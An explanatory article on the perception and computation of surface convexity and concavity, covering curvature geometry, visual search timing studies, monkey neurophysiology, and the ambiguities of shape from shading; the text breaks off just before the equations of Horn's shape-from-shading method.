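# Why judging surfaces convex or concave is fast for people but hard for conventional computers

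## What it means to see a surface as convex or concave

A surface is convex where it bulges towards the viewer and concave where it hollows away. People can usually tell which at a glance, even from a picture. The standard demonstration is a flat disc, white at its upper edge and darkening evenly to black at its lower edge. It looks like a bump, but the same disc looks like a dent when the page is upside down. *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue to Three Dimensional Shape* points out that a simple painted gradient is enough, even if it is not physically accurate. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* reports that "convex" answers peaked for objects that were bright near the top and dark at the bottom, as one would expect if viewers assume that light comes from above.

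Shading suggests a dent less reliably than a bump. In *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, 16 people described shaded discs, and "convex" was the usual answer in almost every condition, including discs with white at the bottom. The clearest exception was a disc with white on the right and no shadow beside it, which seven of the 16 called concave.

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same image, so both readings of it are legitimate. Viewers still see one or the other, without feeling that they are choosing.

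### Curvature and its sign

Stating exactly how the two readings differ takes some geometry. The surface normal at a point is the direction perpendicular to the surface there. *Parts of recognition* (Hoffman and Richards, 1984) compares normals to the spines of a sea urchin. Slant is the angle between the normal and the line of sight. It is zero where the surface directly faces the viewer and 90 degrees where the surface is edge-on. Curvature measures how quickly the normal changes direction as one moves along the surface.

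To find it, slice the surface with a plane that contains the normal. The cut is a curve, and its curvature at the point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Rotating the slicing plane about the normal gives a different curve each time. Around 1760 Leonhard Euler discovered that the directions of greatest and least curvature always lie at right angles to each other. (Spheres and planes, which curve equally in every direction, are trivial cases.) The curvatures in those two directions are the principal curvatures, k₁ and k₂, with k₁ the larger. Let x and y be distances along the two directions, and let z be the depth of the surface below its tangent plane, measured into the object. Then, close to the point,

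z ≈ ½(k₁x² + k₂y²).

On a ball of radius 5 cm, both curvatures are 0.2 per cm, so the surface drops 1 mm below the tangent plane at a distance of 1 cm from where they touch. On the inside of a bowl of the same radius, both curvatures are −0.2 per cm, and the surface rises 1 mm above the plane at that distance.

The signs depend on which way the surface normal points. Hoffman and Richards point it into the object, which makes convex curvature positive. In *Surface shape and curvature scales* (1992), Koenderink and van Doorn point it outwards, which makes convex curvature negative. With convex as positive, the two signs sort surfaces as follows.

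| Surface | k₁ | k₂ | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | + | + | outside of an eggshell |
| Ridge (convex cylinder) | + | 0 | a column |
| Saddle | + | − | a horse's saddle |
| Rut (concave cylinder) | 0 | − | inside of a reed |
| Dent | − | − | inside of an eggshell |

Most of these examples go back to a list that Leon Battista Alberti drew up in 1435. The list left out saddles, and artists and scientists failed to notice for centuries, according to *Local Solid Shape* (Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans, 2015). Yet on a randomly undulating surface of a standard mathematical kind, 57% of the points are saddles. A choice between convex and concave is therefore too simple to describe most real surfaces.

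Turning a surface inside out, as the inverted disc seems to do, reverses both signs. A bump becomes a dent and a ridge becomes a rut, but a saddle stays a saddle. The product k₁k₂, which mathematicians call the Gaussian curvature, is positive for bumps and dents alike and so cannot separate them. Koenderink and van Doorn object to the habit, common in geometry texts, of treating a shape and its mould as the same thing, since "only the cup will hold tea". They propose a pair of measures instead. The shape index,

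s = (2/π) arctan[(k₁ + k₂)/(k₁ − k₂)],

runs from −1 for a spherical dent to +1 for a spherical bump, with the rut at −0.5, the symmetrical saddle at 0 and the ridge at 0.5. The curvedness, √[(k₁² + k₂²)/2], gives the strength of the bend. A marble and a football have the same shape index and very different curvedness.

The sign of curvature is whether a region is convex or concave, regardless of how strongly it bends. It is the aspect of surface shape that people judge correctly most easily. Todd's *The visual perception of 3D shape* describes an experiment in which observers moved a row of dots to match the profile of randomly shaped, textured surfaces. Their settings correlated almost perfectly with the true shapes, so they had the pattern of hills and hollows right. Yet every observer underestimated the height of the relief, by 38% to 75%. Stretching a shape in depth changes how much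 it bends, but Todd and Petrov (2022) note in *The many facets of shape* that its convexities and concavities stay in place.

### Surfaces and flat outlines

The word "convex" also applies to flat figures, where it means something else. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, give an exact test. A figure is convex if and only if the midpoint between every two of its points also lies in the figure, which is true of a disc but not of a crescent. The test doesn't involve depth or a viewer. A machine that works one step at a time can decide whether a figure is convex with very little memory. By Minsky and Papert's theorem, it needs about 20 squares of tape for a figure on a grid of a million squares.

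The convexity of an outline often differs from that of the surface inside it. The shaded disc has a convex outline whether it looks like a bump or a dent. A pear's outline curves inwards at the waist, but the surface there is a saddle rather than a dent, because it still curves outwards around the fruit. Whether part of an outline is convex or concave also depends on which side of it counts as the object. In the well-known drawing that can be seen as either a goblet or two faces, every bulge of a face is a hollow in the goblet.

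Current work on neural networks also uses "convex" to describe flat outlines. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests image-processing networks on pictures of two regions separated by a parabolic arc. A probe is a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activity. With the best network, a probe reached 73% accuracy on these pictures when it was trained using natural images and 98% when it was trained using similar arcs. These results concern outlines and do not directly apply to bumps and dents.

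### The cues to shape

Each eye receives a flat pattern of light, so we must judge a surface from features of that pattern, which vision scientists call cues. One cue is shading, the gradual change of brightness as a surface turns towards or away from a light. Another is texture. Regular markings look flatter as the surface slants more, so a round dot at a slant of 60 degrees looks half as long in one direction as in the other. The outline of an object marks where its surface turns out of sight. A cast shadow gives evidence of where the light is and how far one surface is from another. The two eyes look from slightly different places, and the differences between their views depend on depth. When the object or the viewer moves, near and far parts shift by different amounts in the image.

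The disc on the page has only shading and an outline, and the outline is the same whether the disc is seen as convex or concave. A real bowl on a table may provide all six cues at once. This difference matters for any comparison with machines because, as Todd notes, three distinct views of a moving object are in principle enough to determine its shape unambiguously.

### Machines, programs and networks

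The phrase "conventional computer" tends to conflate a kind of hardware with a kind of software. The hardware is the von Neumann machine, which keeps program and data in one memory and fetches them to a separate processor step by step. The software is the explicit program, a procedure such as the midpoint test whose rules or equations a person has written out.

A learned network is the main alternative to an explicit program. It consists of many simple units, and training on examples sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. People still write the training algorithm, but according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, two critics of rule-based AI, they can give the computer a skill "without having to have a theory of it". The network in *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* (2025), for example, learned from synthetic data alone, and it returns more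 than one shape for images of surfaces that could be either convex or concave.

Learned networks and explicit rules can each run on either a von Neumann machine or parallel hardware. A von Neumann machine runs a learned network by storing the weights in memory as numbers, which the processor fetches, multiplies and adds. Parallel hardware can run an explicit rule such as the midpoint test. Each check in that test involves just three points and doesn't depend on any other check, so the machine could do them all at once and add up the failures. So if an explicit program for seeing shape fails on a laptop, the fault may lie in the rules rather than the laptop.

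### What "fast" and "hard" can mean

The claim is that people judge quickly and effortlessly whether a surface is convex or concave, while the same judgement is hard for conventional computers. Similar claims are decades old. Hoffman and Richards wrote in 1984 that anyone who looks at a statue effortlessly does something that a kindergartener can do but the most sophisticated computers of the day could not. *Collective Computing Circuits Based on Neural Network Models* (1987), from Bell Labs, drew the same contrast for speech recognition and presumed that the brain works massively in parallel. Todd wrote in 2004 that people have little difficulty picking out the edges and outlines of objects among shadows, highlights and changes of surface colour, and that three decades of research had produced no formal algorithm to match them. All three works concern related skills (recognising objects,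 understanding speech, finding edges) and predate today's learned networks.

"Fast" may mean that the reaction time is short, where reaction time is the interval between the appearance of a picture and the viewer's answer. It may also mean that the viewer needs to see the picture only briefly, however long they then take to reply. In a third sense, a judgement is fast if the time it takes does not depend on how many items are on display. Psychologists measure this with the search slope, the extra time it takes to find a target for each item added. If a viewer takes 600 milliseconds to find one dent among five bumps and the same time to find it among 15, the slope is zero. If 15 bumps take 1,000 milliseconds, the slope is 40 milliseconds per item. A judgement can be fast in one sense and slow in another, since a viewer can take a long time to answer even when the slope is zero.

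Speed also depends on what people are asked to judge. Koenderink and colleagues had three observers, all familiar with the theory, watch a rotating surface on a screen and mark its shape index and its curvedness on two scales. Their median times were 2.7, 8.0 and 13.8 seconds, which the researchers considered short for such a task, and their settings on the shape scale were at least ten times finer than a sorting into broad categories. The experimenters had coloured the two faces of the surface differently so that observers could tell convex from concave without having to work it out from shading.

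Judging whether a surface is convex or concave is hard for computers partly because a single image does not determine the surface's shape. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when its data allow no solution, several solutions, or solutions that change greatly with small errors. Seeing shape in a single picture is ill-posed because, as Hoffman and Richards explain, infinitely many states of the world are consistent with any one retinal image. A faster computer cannot resolve this ambiguity without more data or a prior assumption, meaning something the perceiver takes to be likely before looking.

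A problem can also be hard because there are too many possible answers to search. A line drawing with 20 edges, each either convex or concave, allows just over a million combinations, and every further edge doubles the number. A clever method can sometimes skip nearly all the combinations, but for the class of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, nobody knows a method that is fast on every case.

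Or the hardware may be unsuited to the work, if a processor has to perform one at a time the steps that a brain shares among millions of neurons. Hoffman and Richards point out that how quickly something can be computed depends on the available hardware and algorithms as well as the task. They treat this as a separate question from whether the image contains the necessary information.

The remaining difficulty is that people recognize a dent without being able to say how, and a programmer cannot write a program from rules that nobody can state. The midpoint test avoids this problem because the convexity of a flat figure can be defined in one sentence, using points the program already has. The curvature of a surface can be defined just as exactly, but the definition uses depths, which a photograph does not record.

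## How quickly people make the judgement

Psychologists usually time these judgements with visual search. An observer reports as quickly as possible whether one item in a display, the target, differs from the others, the distractors. The target is present on a random half of the trials. The experimenter varies the number of items to measure the search slope, which is the increase in response time per added item. Rensink and Cavanagh (2004), in *The influence of cast shadows on visual search*, asked observers to keep errors below 10%, because people can answer faster by guessing more.

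Suppose an observer checks the items one at a time and each check takes 50 milliseconds. When there is no target, the observer has to check every item, so each additional item adds 50 milliseconds. When there is a target, the observer finds it about halfway through on average and can stop, so each additional item adds only 25 milliseconds. One-by-one search should therefore produce slopes that are well above zero and about twice as steep when the target is absent. If the visual system instead handles all the items at once, additional items add almost no time, and the target seems to pop out of the display. This is why psychologists read a flat slope as a sign of parallel processing.

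Real slopes do not fall neatly into two groups. Sun (1996) notes in *Three-Dimensional Shape from Shading* that some researchers prefer to think of a continuum, in which harder tasks demand more attention and so produce steeper slopes.

### Bumps among dents

Kleffner and Ramachandran applied the method to shaded discs in *On the Perception of Shape from Shading* (1992). Five experienced observers searched displays of 1, 6 or 12 discs. In the main condition, the shading ran from top to bottom, so bumps and dents differed only in which end was white. In one control condition, the shading ran from left to right, which makes it much less clear whether a disc bulges or recedes. In another, the discs changed abruptly from white to black, which gives little impression of depth.

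| Shading of the discs | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) | Time added by going from 1 disc to 12 (ms, present / absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, top to bottom | 4 | 5 | 44 / 55 |
| Gradual, left to right | 22 | 50 | 242 / 550 |
| Abrupt step | 8 | 18 | 88 / 198 |

With vertical shading, adding 11 discs slowed the observers by about a twentieth of a second, whether or not there was a target. With horizontal shading, it slowed them by a quarter of a second when there was a target and by more than half a second when there wasn't, close to the two-to-one ratio expected if people search the discs one by one. The two kinds of disc have the same gradient, rotated by a quarter turn. When the gradient is horizontal, viewers can't use it in the usual way to judge whether a disc is convex or concave, because they expect light to come from above.

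Kleffner and Ramachandran concluded that the discs with an abrupt step did not pop out, and the ratio between the two slopes supports them. But 8 milliseconds per item is much closer to the 4 of the main condition than to the 22 of horizontal shading, so the step discs partly popped out even though they hardly look solid. Some of the advantage of vertical shading may therefore come from noticing which discs are white on top, without perceiving shape.

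Practice also made a difference. The experienced observers found bumps among dents as easily as dents among bumps, but naive observers found dents much more easily. A simple difference in the pattern of light and dark cannot explain this asymmetry, because that difference is the same whichever kind of disc is the target.

### Cubes seen for less than a tenth of a second

Enns and Rensink (1990), in *Influence of Scene-Based Properties on Visual Search*, found that people searched quickly among drawings of cubes whose three visible faces were white, grey and black. An upside-down cube popped out from upright ones. People searched slowly when patterns in the same three tones looked flat, such as a set of tiles. The upside-down drawing can be seen in three dimensions in two ways, as a cube lit from below or as a hollow corner lit from above. Rensink and Cavanagh cite the result as evidence that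 people quickly register the direction of lighting, whereas Sun cites it as evidence about shape.

In these experiments the observers could look until they answered. Sun, working with Pietro Perona at the California Institute of Technology, limited the viewing time. Each display of 3, 12 or 24 items lasted between 16 and 400 milliseconds. It was followed by a blank of at most 26 milliseconds and then a mask, a screen of similar items in assorted orientations that stopped observers from getting more information from the display. Observers then said whether the display had contained a target. Ten people took part, all but one of them unaware of the purpose, and each practised until their performance stopped improving, usually for two sessions of about 1,000 trials. Sun and Perona measured how much time an observer needed between the start of the display and the start of the mask to be right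 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

For an upside-down shaded cube among upright ones, that time was under 80 milliseconds and hardly rose with the number of cubes. Going from 3 cubes to 24 added about 17 milliseconds, compared with about 110 milliseconds when the cubes were plain line drawings.

| Distractors | Target | Additional exposure needed per item (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Upright shaded cubes | Upside-down shaded cube | 0.8 |
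| Upright shaded corners in circles | Upside-down shaded corner | 0.6 |
| Upright line cubes | Upside-down line cube | 5.2 |
| Y-shaped line junctions | Upside-down junction | 6.0 |
| Flat patterns in the same three tones | The same pattern upside down | more than 3.0 |
| Upside-down shaded cubes | Upright shaded cube | 6.5 |
| Upside-down shaded corners in circles | Upright shaded corner | 3.4 |

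Only the slopes of 0.8 and 0.6 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In displays of three items, the flat patterns were no harder than the cubes, and some were easier. They became harder only as more items were added, so the cubes' advantage did not come from being easier to tell apart individually. The corners in circles lost their advantage when Sun separated the three shaded regions with gaps of about a fifth of a degree, and observers no longer described them as solid.

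These slopes are not comparable with Kleffner and Ramachandran's because they measure how much longer people need to look at the display for each added item, not how much longer they take to respond. A slope of 5 milliseconds per item therefore counts as flat in Kleffner and Ramachandran's study but as evidence of item-by-item search in Sun's.

The two methods also give different results for line drawings. According to Sun, Enns and Rensink reported in a 1991 follow-up that reaction times for line cubes rose from about 500 to about 700 milliseconds as the number of items went from 1 to 12. For line patterns that did not look solid, they rose from 500 to more than 1,000. Enns and Rensink inferred that people extract solid shape from line drawings rapidly and in parallel. But the rise for cubes is about 18 milliseconds per item, not far below the 22 that counted as slow for discs shaded from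 left to right. Sun suggests that people can use lines to recover shape only when a display lasts longer than about 250 milliseconds, which would mean that the fastest judgements depend on shading.

### What the observer detects

The cubes show the same asymmetry as the discs did for naive observers. An upside-down cube among upright ones is easy to find, but an upright cube among upside-down ones is very hard to find. With 24 items, none of the five observers reached a steady level of accuracy on the harder search, even at the longest exposures. Because the two displays differ by half a turn, any explanation based on flat features, such as edge angles or contrast, would predict equal performance.

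The observers described upright cubes as vividly solid, and none saw any depth in a background of upside-down ones. The easy search therefore seems to involve spotting one item that does not look solid among many that do. This counts against a common explanation of such asymmetries, that the visual system has a detector for the target but not for the distractors, which in this case would have to be a detector for dents or for cubes lit from below. Spotting an item that does not look solid is also a weaker ability than telling a bump from a dent, and the word "convexity" in summaries of this research can hide the difference.

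Sun went further and argued that people mainly detect apparent reflectance, which is how light or dark a surface's material seems after the visual system has allowed for the lighting. When a drawing looks like a solid cube, its white, grey and black faces seem to be made of one material under uneven light. When it looks flat, the faces seem to be painted in three different shades. An upside-down cube would then be easy to find among upright ones because it alone seems to have several shades of paint, while an upright cube would be hard to find among upside-down ones.

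To test this, Sun used patterns of three adjoining panels that were easy to tell apart when they looked flat. Stereo goggles and perspective made the panels appear folded. Five naive observers, who saw each display for 120 milliseconds, became significantly worse at finding the target, but only when the fold let the different greys look like shading on a single material. Two observers also showed the cube-like asymmetry with flat displays that reproduced the proposed pattern of reflectances. Sun did not rule out a direct effect of shape but judged it comparatively weak.

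The argument changes the account of what pops out, but shape is still part of the explanation. The visual system can treat a dark face as shaded only if it has already taken the face to be turned away from the light, so it must have worked out some shape within the same brief exposure. The search experiments do not establish that the observer could have named that shape.

Cast shadows give a similar result. Rensink and Cavanagh drew upright posts, each with a dark four-sided patch attached at its foot, and asked ten observers to find the patch that lay at a different angle. Search took 13.4 milliseconds per item when the patches looked like shadows on the ground, but only 4.8 when the display was upside down. The difference disappeared when the patches were incompatible with shadows, either because light and dark were swapped or because each patch had a white border. They propose that early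 vision identifies the patches as shadows and then discounts them, which makes their shapes harder to use. An interpretation of the scene thus forms quickly even when it slows the search. In both studies, people find it harder to search for a pattern of brightness once their visual system attributes it to the lighting.

In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2005) also questioned whether these results carry over from neat displays to less regular scenes. In the cube experiments, every distractor had the same shape, orientation and shading, so an observer could succeed by noticing a break in a repeated pattern. When the researchers removed that regularity, people were very poor at spotting an object lit from a different direction from its neighbours. They were also poor at spotting inconsistent lighting in altered photographs of real scenes.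 The visual system therefore does not seem to check quickly whether lighting is consistent across a whole scene. It could still judge each object's shape quickly by making an assumption about the light at that spot, but pop-out in a grid of identical cubes is not evidence that it does so in a cluttered room.

### Exposure time and response time

The 80 milliseconds for shaded cubes is an exposure time, whereas the half a second or more for line cubes is a reaction time. Sun's result does not depend on how fast the observers pressed a key. They may still have been working out the shape after 80 milliseconds, because a mask cuts off new information but may not stop the brain from processing what it has already taken in.

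A reaction time includes the time spent deciding and moving, as well as perceiving. Enns and Rensink's observers took about 500 milliseconds even with a single item on the screen, and most of that time would remain if the task were trivial. Psychologists therefore prefer slopes to raw reaction times. A slope measures how much time each additional item adds, so it excludes the stages that every trial shares.

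Both kinds of measurement come from a task in which observers only decide whether a target is present. Observers take much longer when they have to describe the surface, as Koenderink and colleagues' observers did by marking shape and curvedness on scales. A viewer may notice an odd cube after looking for less than a tenth of a second, but need half a second to report it and several seconds to report how strongly a surface bends.

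### Neurons that prefer bumps or dents

Search tasks rarely ask anyone to say "convex" or "concave", but monkeys can learn to give that answer with an eye movement while experimenters record from their neurons or stimulate them. Verhoef, Vogels and Janssen (2015), in *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, trained two rhesus monkeys to classify surfaces shown as random-dot stereograms. These are fields of scattered dots that differ slightly between the left and right eyes, which makes a surface appear to bulge towards the viewer or hollow away. The monkey looked to one side for convex and to the other for concave as soon as it was ready, and received apple juice for a correct answer. The whole surface could lie nearer than the point on which the monkey fixed its eyes, level with it or farther away, which discouraged the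 animals from judging by the dots' distance instead of the surface's shape.

The researchers controlled the difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that lay on the surface, which they call stereo-coherence. The remaining dots had random depths. The shape was clear at 100% coherence, but at 0% there was no shape to see, and the computer randomly rewarded guesses.

In at least two parts of the monkey brain, some neurons respond more strongly to convex surfaces and others to concave ones. These parts are the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, and the anterior intraparietal area, which helps to guide the hand in grasping. In both, neurons with the same preference lie close together, so a small electric current can excite many of them at once. If the monkey's judgement relies on these neurons, applying a current among those that prefer convex shapes should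 make the monkey answer "convex" more often.

Electrically stimulating neurons in the inferior temporal cortex can change how quickly and accurately monkeys judge whether a shape is convex or concave. Scientific American's *Shape-Shifting* describes the first such experiment, published in 2012. When the current excited neurons that respond most to convex shapes, the monkeys reported convex shapes faster. When it excited neurons that respond most to the opposite of the shape on the screen, the monkeys generally took longer and made more mistakes. If the picture was unclear enough, they consistently reported the wrong shape. Ed Connor of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved, told the magazine that the experiment showed a causal link between neural activity and behaviour, whereas many studies show only a correlation.

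Verhoef and colleagues later repeated the test at eight places in the inferior temporal cortex of one of the monkeys. On average, the current shifted the monkey's choices towards the neurons' preferred shape as much as adding 12 percentage points of stereo-coherence would have. In a picture of 100 dots, that is like moving 12 more dots from random depths onto the preferred surface. The current also sped up the monkey's choices of the preferred shape.

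Stimulating the anterior intraparietal area gave less consistent results. In the first monkey, applying a current at 16 places where neurons clearly preferred one shape shifted choices towards that shape by an average of 10.2 percentage points of coherence, and the shift was significant at nine of them. At 23 nearby places without a preference, the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was largest where the neurons' natural activity best predicted the monkey's choices from trial to trial. The current tended to slow the monkey's answers, unlike in the inferior temporal cortex.

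In the second monkey, the current produced more "concave" answers whichever shape the neurons preferred. The researchers suspected that it was pushing the monkey's eyes towards the side that stood for "concave". To check, they gave both monkeys a task with no shapes, which was to look at whichever of two dots appeared first. Stimulation biased the second monkey towards the "concave" side as strongly as if the dot there had appeared 43 milliseconds earlier. For the first monkey, the bias was equivalent to 8.7 milliseconds. When the second monkey answered by looking up or down instead, the bias towards "concave" disappeared, but stimulation still didn't make it choose the neurons' preferred shape more often. Its reaction times did depend on which shape the stimulated neurons preferred, at least when it answered by looking left or right. This is some evidence that the area contributes to the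 judgement, but the evidence for the inferior temporal cortex is much stronger. The two areas are also connected, so a current in one may act partly through the other.

The monkeys' response times in these experiments set an upper limit on how long the judgement took them. The current started 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared and stopped when the eyes began to move. It lasted 209 milliseconds on average in one monkey and 272 in the other, so the animals answered after roughly 260 and 320 milliseconds. Those times include signals travelling from the eye, the decision and the start of the eye movement. The monkeys took only about 50 milliseconds longer than in the task with two dots, which suggests that judging the shape added little time. The difference does not measure how long shape perception takes, because choosing the earlier dot also takes time. The monkeys had long practice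 with a single type of surface, and an eye movement is quicker than a key press, so their times do not translate directly into human ones.

Other parts of the brain contribute too. *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision* reports an experiment in which researchers used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence CIP, an area farther back in the parietal lobe. When 20% of the dots lay on the surface, two monkeys' accuracy at telling convex from concave fell by 4% and 2%. These losses were statistically reliable but so small that the monkeys must have had other ways to judge the shape. Silencing CIP also reduced activity in the part of the inferior temporal cortex where stimulation changes the monkeys' choices.

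These monkeys all judged shape from differences between the two eyes' views, which specify whether a surface is convex or concave. The human search experiments mostly used shading, which leaves this ambiguous. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, recorded from neurons at an intermediate stage of vision, using eight solid shapes, each lit from above, below, left and right. The neurons responded selectively to both the shape and the direction of the light, and the two kinds of selectivity were linked. As a group, the neurons did not favour any one direction of light, so the preference for light from above that matters so much in the search experiments does not appear at this stage as a majority of neurons preferring that direction.

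*Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention*, a 2025 study, describes an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which participants either judged whether a shaded item was convex or concave or reported a colour inside it. Judging the shape produced more activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, mainly on the right side. The 2025 study itself used electrical signals at the scalp and found that attention alters the brain's response to shape from shading. These results are compatible with a rapid first estimate of shape that later areas refine when the viewer needs to report it, but they are difficult to reconcile with the idea that an early, automatic stage of vision is solely responsible for the judgement.

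## Why a single image does not settle the shape

The equation for the brightness of a matte surface shows exactly why a bump and a dent can produce the same image.

### The brightness of a matte surface

A matte surface, such as plaster or unglazed clay, scatters light so evenly that it looks equally bright from every direction. Its brightness depends on how squarely it faces the light and on its albedo, the fraction of the light that it reflects. Let **n** be the surface normal, drawn as an arrow one unit long, and let **s** be an arrow of the same length pointing towards a distant light. The brightness is

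I = ρ (**n** · **s**),

where ρ is the albedo and **n** · **s** is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A patch that faces away from the light gets a negative cosine, and its brightness is zero.

The next step is to write the normal in terms of the shape. Let x run to the right across the image and y run upwards, and let z be the height of the surface towards the viewer. (The curvature formula given earlier measured z the other way, into the object.) If z_x and z_y are the slopes of the surface in the two directions, the normal is proportional to (−z_x, −z_y, 1). Dividing by the length of that arrow gives

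I = ρ (−z_x s_x − z_y s_y + s_z) / √(1 + z_x² + z_y²).

Replacing z with −z turns the surface inside out. Both slopes change sign, but the square root stays the same because it contains only their squares. If the light also moves to the opposite side, s_x and s_y change sign while s_z does not. The two sign changes in each product of a slope and a light component cancel, so the brightness at every point is the same as before, whatever the shape.

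For example, a bump with an albedo of 1 might have a slope z_y of −0.5 above its middle and +0.5 below it. If the light is above the viewer's line of sight, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), the brightness is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8)/1.118, or 0.98, on the upper side and (−0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8)/1.118, or 0.45, on the lower side. A dent with the opposite slopes has the same upper and lower brightnesses as the bump if the light is below the line of sight, at (0, −0.6, 0.8).

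| Surface | Light | Upper side | Middle | Lower side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | from above | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Dent | from below | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Dent | from above | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Bump | from behind the viewer | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Dent | from behind the viewer | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The first three rows show that a viewer who knows where the light is can usually tell a bump from a dent. The last two rows are the exception because the light is directly behind the viewer, as in a flash photograph. That light has no sideways part to reverse, so a bump and a dent look identical even under the same light.

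The same shading can also come from a saddle. Reversing only the left-right curvature of a simple bump turns it into a saddle, and if the left-right part of the light is reversed too, the brightness stays the same. Erens, Kappers and Koenderink (1993) point out in *Perception of local shape from shading* that one shaded patch can therefore be interpreted in at least four ways, as a bump, a dent or either of two saddles.

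The researchers tested whether people could do any better. Four trained observers sorted shaded patches into eight equal bands of the shape index, while the light came at random from one of four directions. A ragged mask hid the outline of each patch. The two observers whose results they reported in full were right 13.4% and 16.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The observers could still tell round shapes from elongated ones. The reversals don't change that difference, because it depends on the relative sizes of the curvatures, not their signs.

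### What can break the tie

A cast shadow is the most direct way to reduce the ambiguity. When Erens and colleagues added a small stick whose shadow showed the direction of the light, observers placed dents towards the concave end of the scale and bumps towards the convex end, but still confused both with saddles. The brightness equation predicts this confusion too, because the bright side of a saddle can lie in any direction relative to the light.

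Cast shadows also help distinguish a bump from a dent. A tall bump lit from above casts its shadow downwards, beyond its outline. In a deep dent lit from below, the lower rim blocks the light and the shadow stays inside the hollow.

Light also bounces between the walls of a dent, because they face each other, but not between the sides of a bump. In *Shape from Shading*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Horn (1970) calculated the effect for two matte planes that meet at a right angle, like walls in the corner of a room. If each plane reflects a fraction k of the light, a single bounce multiplies the contrast between them by (2 − k)/(2 + k). For white walls that reflect 80% of the light, this reduces the contrast to 43% of its original value. On the outside of the same corner, no light passes between the planes, so the contrast is not reduced. To use this cue, though, a viewer has to know roughly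 what the contrast would have been without the bounce.

A highlight on the surface does not distinguish the bump in the example from the dent lit from below, because it appears at the same point of the image in both cases. It lies where the normal is halfway between the direction of the light and the direction of the viewer, which on the bump is a point on the upper side where the slope is −1/3. A highlight on something else in the scene can settle the question, however. If a ball lies nearby, the viewer already knows that it is convex, so the highlight on it shows which side the light is on.

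At the outline of a smooth object, the line of sight grazes the surface, so the normal lies in the image plane, at a right angle to the outline. Horn and Brooks use this fact to supply the missing information in *Shape from Shading*, a later book with the same title as the thesis. But the normal points outwards from a ball and inwards from the rim of a round hole, so a viewer can tell its direction only by knowing which side of the outline is the object.

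### The bas-relief ambiguity

Turning a surface inside out is one case of a broader ambiguity. Sculptors have known since antiquity that a shallow carving can look fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, show a pair of marble reliefs that look solid from in front although the figures rise only 5 centimetres from the background. They prove that a matte surface z = f(x, y), seen from far away, has a whole family of such doubles:

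f̄(x, y) = λ f(x, y) + μx + νy.

The number λ stretches or flattens the surface in depth, and μ and ν tilt it by adding a sloping plane. For the images to match, the light has to move to

**s̄** = (s_x, s_y, μs_x + νs_y + λs_z),

and the albedo has to change to

ρ̄ = (ρ/|λ|) √[(1 + (λf_x + μ)² + (λf_y + ν)²) / (1 + f_x² + f_y²)].

Suppose the bump in the example becomes half as high, so that λ is 0.5 and the slopes are ∓0.25. Doubling the strength of the light and halving the albedo doesn't change the image, so the formulas allow one free choice. With the light at (0, 1.2, 0.8), the albedo is 1 at the middle of the bump and 0.92 on its sides. The upper side then has a brightness of 0.92 × (0.25 × 1.2 + 0.8)/1.031, which is 0.98 as before, and the lower side has a brightness of 0.45. The half-height bump therefore produces the same image as the original if the light is stronger and at a lower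 angle and the paint is 8% darker on the slopes.

Surfaces with different depths can often look alike even without a change in albedo. Belhumeur and colleagues took a laser scan of a human head and scaled its depth by factors (λ) from 0.5 to 1.5, leaving the albedo unchanged. Under suitable lights, the heads look almost the same from the front. When the head is flattened tenfold, however, the shading reveals that the relief is shallow.

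When λ is positive, the shadows match as well. Leonardo da Vinci objected that low relief fails to reproduce the shadows of full sculpture, and he was right if the light stays the same. But for a figure carved on its own, some other position of the light always gives the correct shadows. In a scene with several figures, the shadows that one figure casts on another remain wrong. However many photographs are taken from a fixed viewpoint, neither an algorithm nor a biological process can tell the two objects apart without some knowledge of the shape, the albedo or the light. If the viewer moves by a small unknown amount, the depth of the relief remains ambiguous, although a large movement reveals it.

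A negative λ turns the surface inside out, and the ambiguity between convex and concave is the case where λ is −1. If the surface's albedo is known to be the same everywhere, three or more pictures under different, unknown lights rule out every member of the family except the true surface and its reversal. Cast shadows then decide between the two, because they match only when λ is positive.

A highlight constrains the depth of the relief, but not the choice between bump and dent. It appears where the surface normal points halfway between the viewer and the light. On the flattened bump, that requires a slope of about −0.53, but the slope where the highlight was is only −0.25, so the highlight moves or disappears. Belhumeur and colleagues doubt that this helps people much. They cite an experiment with pictures of sculptures in which observers got the overall shape right but misjudged the depth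 of the relief, much as in the experiment Todd describes.

### Solving an equation for the shape

A program that recovers shape from shading has to solve the brightness equation for the slopes of the surface. At each point, the photograph supplies one number, the brightness, but the surface has two unknown slopes. With the light at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and an albedo of 1, a brightness of 0.80 fits every patch whose normal makes an angle of 37 degrees with the light, including one that faces the viewer and one that slants upwards by 74 degrees.

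Horn found a way to link neighbouring points so that their brightnesses jointly determine the surface. Write p and q for the two slopes, E(x, y) for the brightness in the photograph and R(p, q) for the brightness that a patch with those slopes would have under the given light. The equation to solve is

E(x, y) = R(p, q).

The method traces curves across the surface. Ikeuchi and Horn (1981), in *Numerical Shape from Shading and Occluding Boundaries*, write its five equations in a simple form, where s now stands for progress along a curve and a subscript for a rate of change:

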